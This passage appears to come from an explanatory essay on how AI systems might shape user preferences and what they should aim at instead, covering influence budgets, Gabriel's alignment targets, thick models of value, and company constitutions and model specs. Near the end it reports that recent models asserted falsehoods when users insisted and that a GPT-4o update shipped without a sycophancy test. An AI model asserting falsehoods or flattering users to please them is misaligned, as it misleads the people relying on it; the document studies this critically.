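Suppose a woman's interest in conspiracy theories would have stayed at 2 on a ten-point scale, but a recommendation system raises it to 3, 4 and 5 over three weeks. The distances from her baseline are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. If the budget B is 5 and δ is 4, the system exceeds its budget in the third week. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula caps the distance from the baseline, so a slow drift would eventually reach the limit too.

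The sum counts a lasting change again every week, so a one-point shift that lasted a year would use up 52 points of the budget. The budget could therefore rule out a course that gave someone a lasting love of poetry. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing educational systems with a human tutor instead, since a tutor would also have changed the pupil. They also accept that a baseline without intervention suits addiction badly, because leaving an addict's preferences alone may harm the addict.

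Nobody can observe what a user's preferences would have been under the baseline. Companies could estimate the average difference by randomly assigning people to different versions of a product, as Kirk and colleagues did with warm and cold chatbots. But an average can hide large changes in opposite directions.

Kanwal and Tran call their conditions "meta-preferences", or preferences about how one's preferences may change. But they drew up the conditions without asking any users, and they leave the measures, the limits and the baseline for later work. The endorsement condition also relies on the user's final preferences, which the system may have shaped. Carroll and colleagues found the same weakness in scoring a system by its user's final preferences. The influence budget would limit the problem only if somebody could measure influence well enough to enforce it.

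### Aiming at something other than preferences

Some philosophers and AI researchers would stop treating preferences as the target. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished several things a system could follow. Suppose the driver tells an assistant to write to his doctor and cancel his tablets. If it follows his instructions, it writes the letter. If it follows his preferences, it considers his past choices or what he would choose if he understood the risk. If it serves his interests, it tries to protect his health. If it follows moral values, it also considers his passengers, who would be in danger if he had a stroke at the wheel.

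Interests come closest to needs. But Gabriel did not think a system should simply serve its user's interests, since these can conflict with what other people are owed. He also thought people will go on disagreeing about values, so the central task is to find principles for AI that they can still accept as fair.

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), argue that a system should meet standards that suit its social role, and that the people it affects should help set those standards. A pharmacist's job, for example, is not to sell customers whatever they prefer. A health assistant with similar standards could warn the driver plainly and still leave the decision to him. This resembles how societies already handle experts, and it shares the drawback that professional bodies can be slow, self-interested or wrong.

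*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to the institutions around AI. A user wants meaningful connection, the platform records daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue, so each level loses more of what the user cared about. Preferences also lose information, because if someone puts career before family, their preference ranking is the same whether they are ambitious or under pressure. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would also record why people hold a value and how it relates to their other values.

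One such method is to interview people about what they would pay attention to in a hard decision. Participants considered how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. The interviewer, a language model, steered them away from slogans like "pro-life" and "pro-choice" and towards what they would look for in a good answer, such as kindness or support.

The new proxy is a person's values as recorded by an interviewer, under rules about what counts as a value. One version would exclude anything people want only as a means to something else, such as wealth. This makes sense in a theory of the good life, but a family that can't afford food might mention money first, and its need would be real even if money didn't count as a value. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations, so there is little evidence on whether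 it would serve people better than relying on their preferences.

### Writing the aim down

AI companies already use a simpler method: they describe in plain language how they want their models to behave. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic tells its Claude models not to flatter people or encourage reliance that isn't in their interest. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend improves their lives, not because they feel compelled to. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but someone who has said they want to learn may need one.

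In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to help users rather than flatter them, and in October 2025 it added guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Both companies have therefore rejected approval and engagement as aims in themselves. Their models are instead meant to serve the user's long-term interests, which they have to estimate during the conversation, often with little information about the user's life.

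Edelman and colleagues doubt that plain text can guide a model reliably. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas. Each new case requires interpretation, and adding a rule to fix one error may cause others. A defender of plain text could reply that people also interpret short principles case by case, and that a detailed formal scheme would have to settle questions nobody has thought of yet.

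Models might not follow written guidance. OpenAI's Model Spec already warned against sycophancy in February 2025, but the company had no release test for it when it released the GPT-4o update two months later.

More recent models still fall short. In the long test conversations described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra usually asserted a falsehood because the user insisted. An assistant can argue for the view a user leans toward without breaking either company's rules, but asserting a falsehood because the user insists is harder to reconcile with them.

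These tests don't show that the documents are useless, because the models might have been more sycophantic without them. To find out, a company could train two copies of a model, one with the document and one without, and compare what happens to the people who use each copy. If it only had another model judge how well the answers fitted the document, it would have a new score to optimise.
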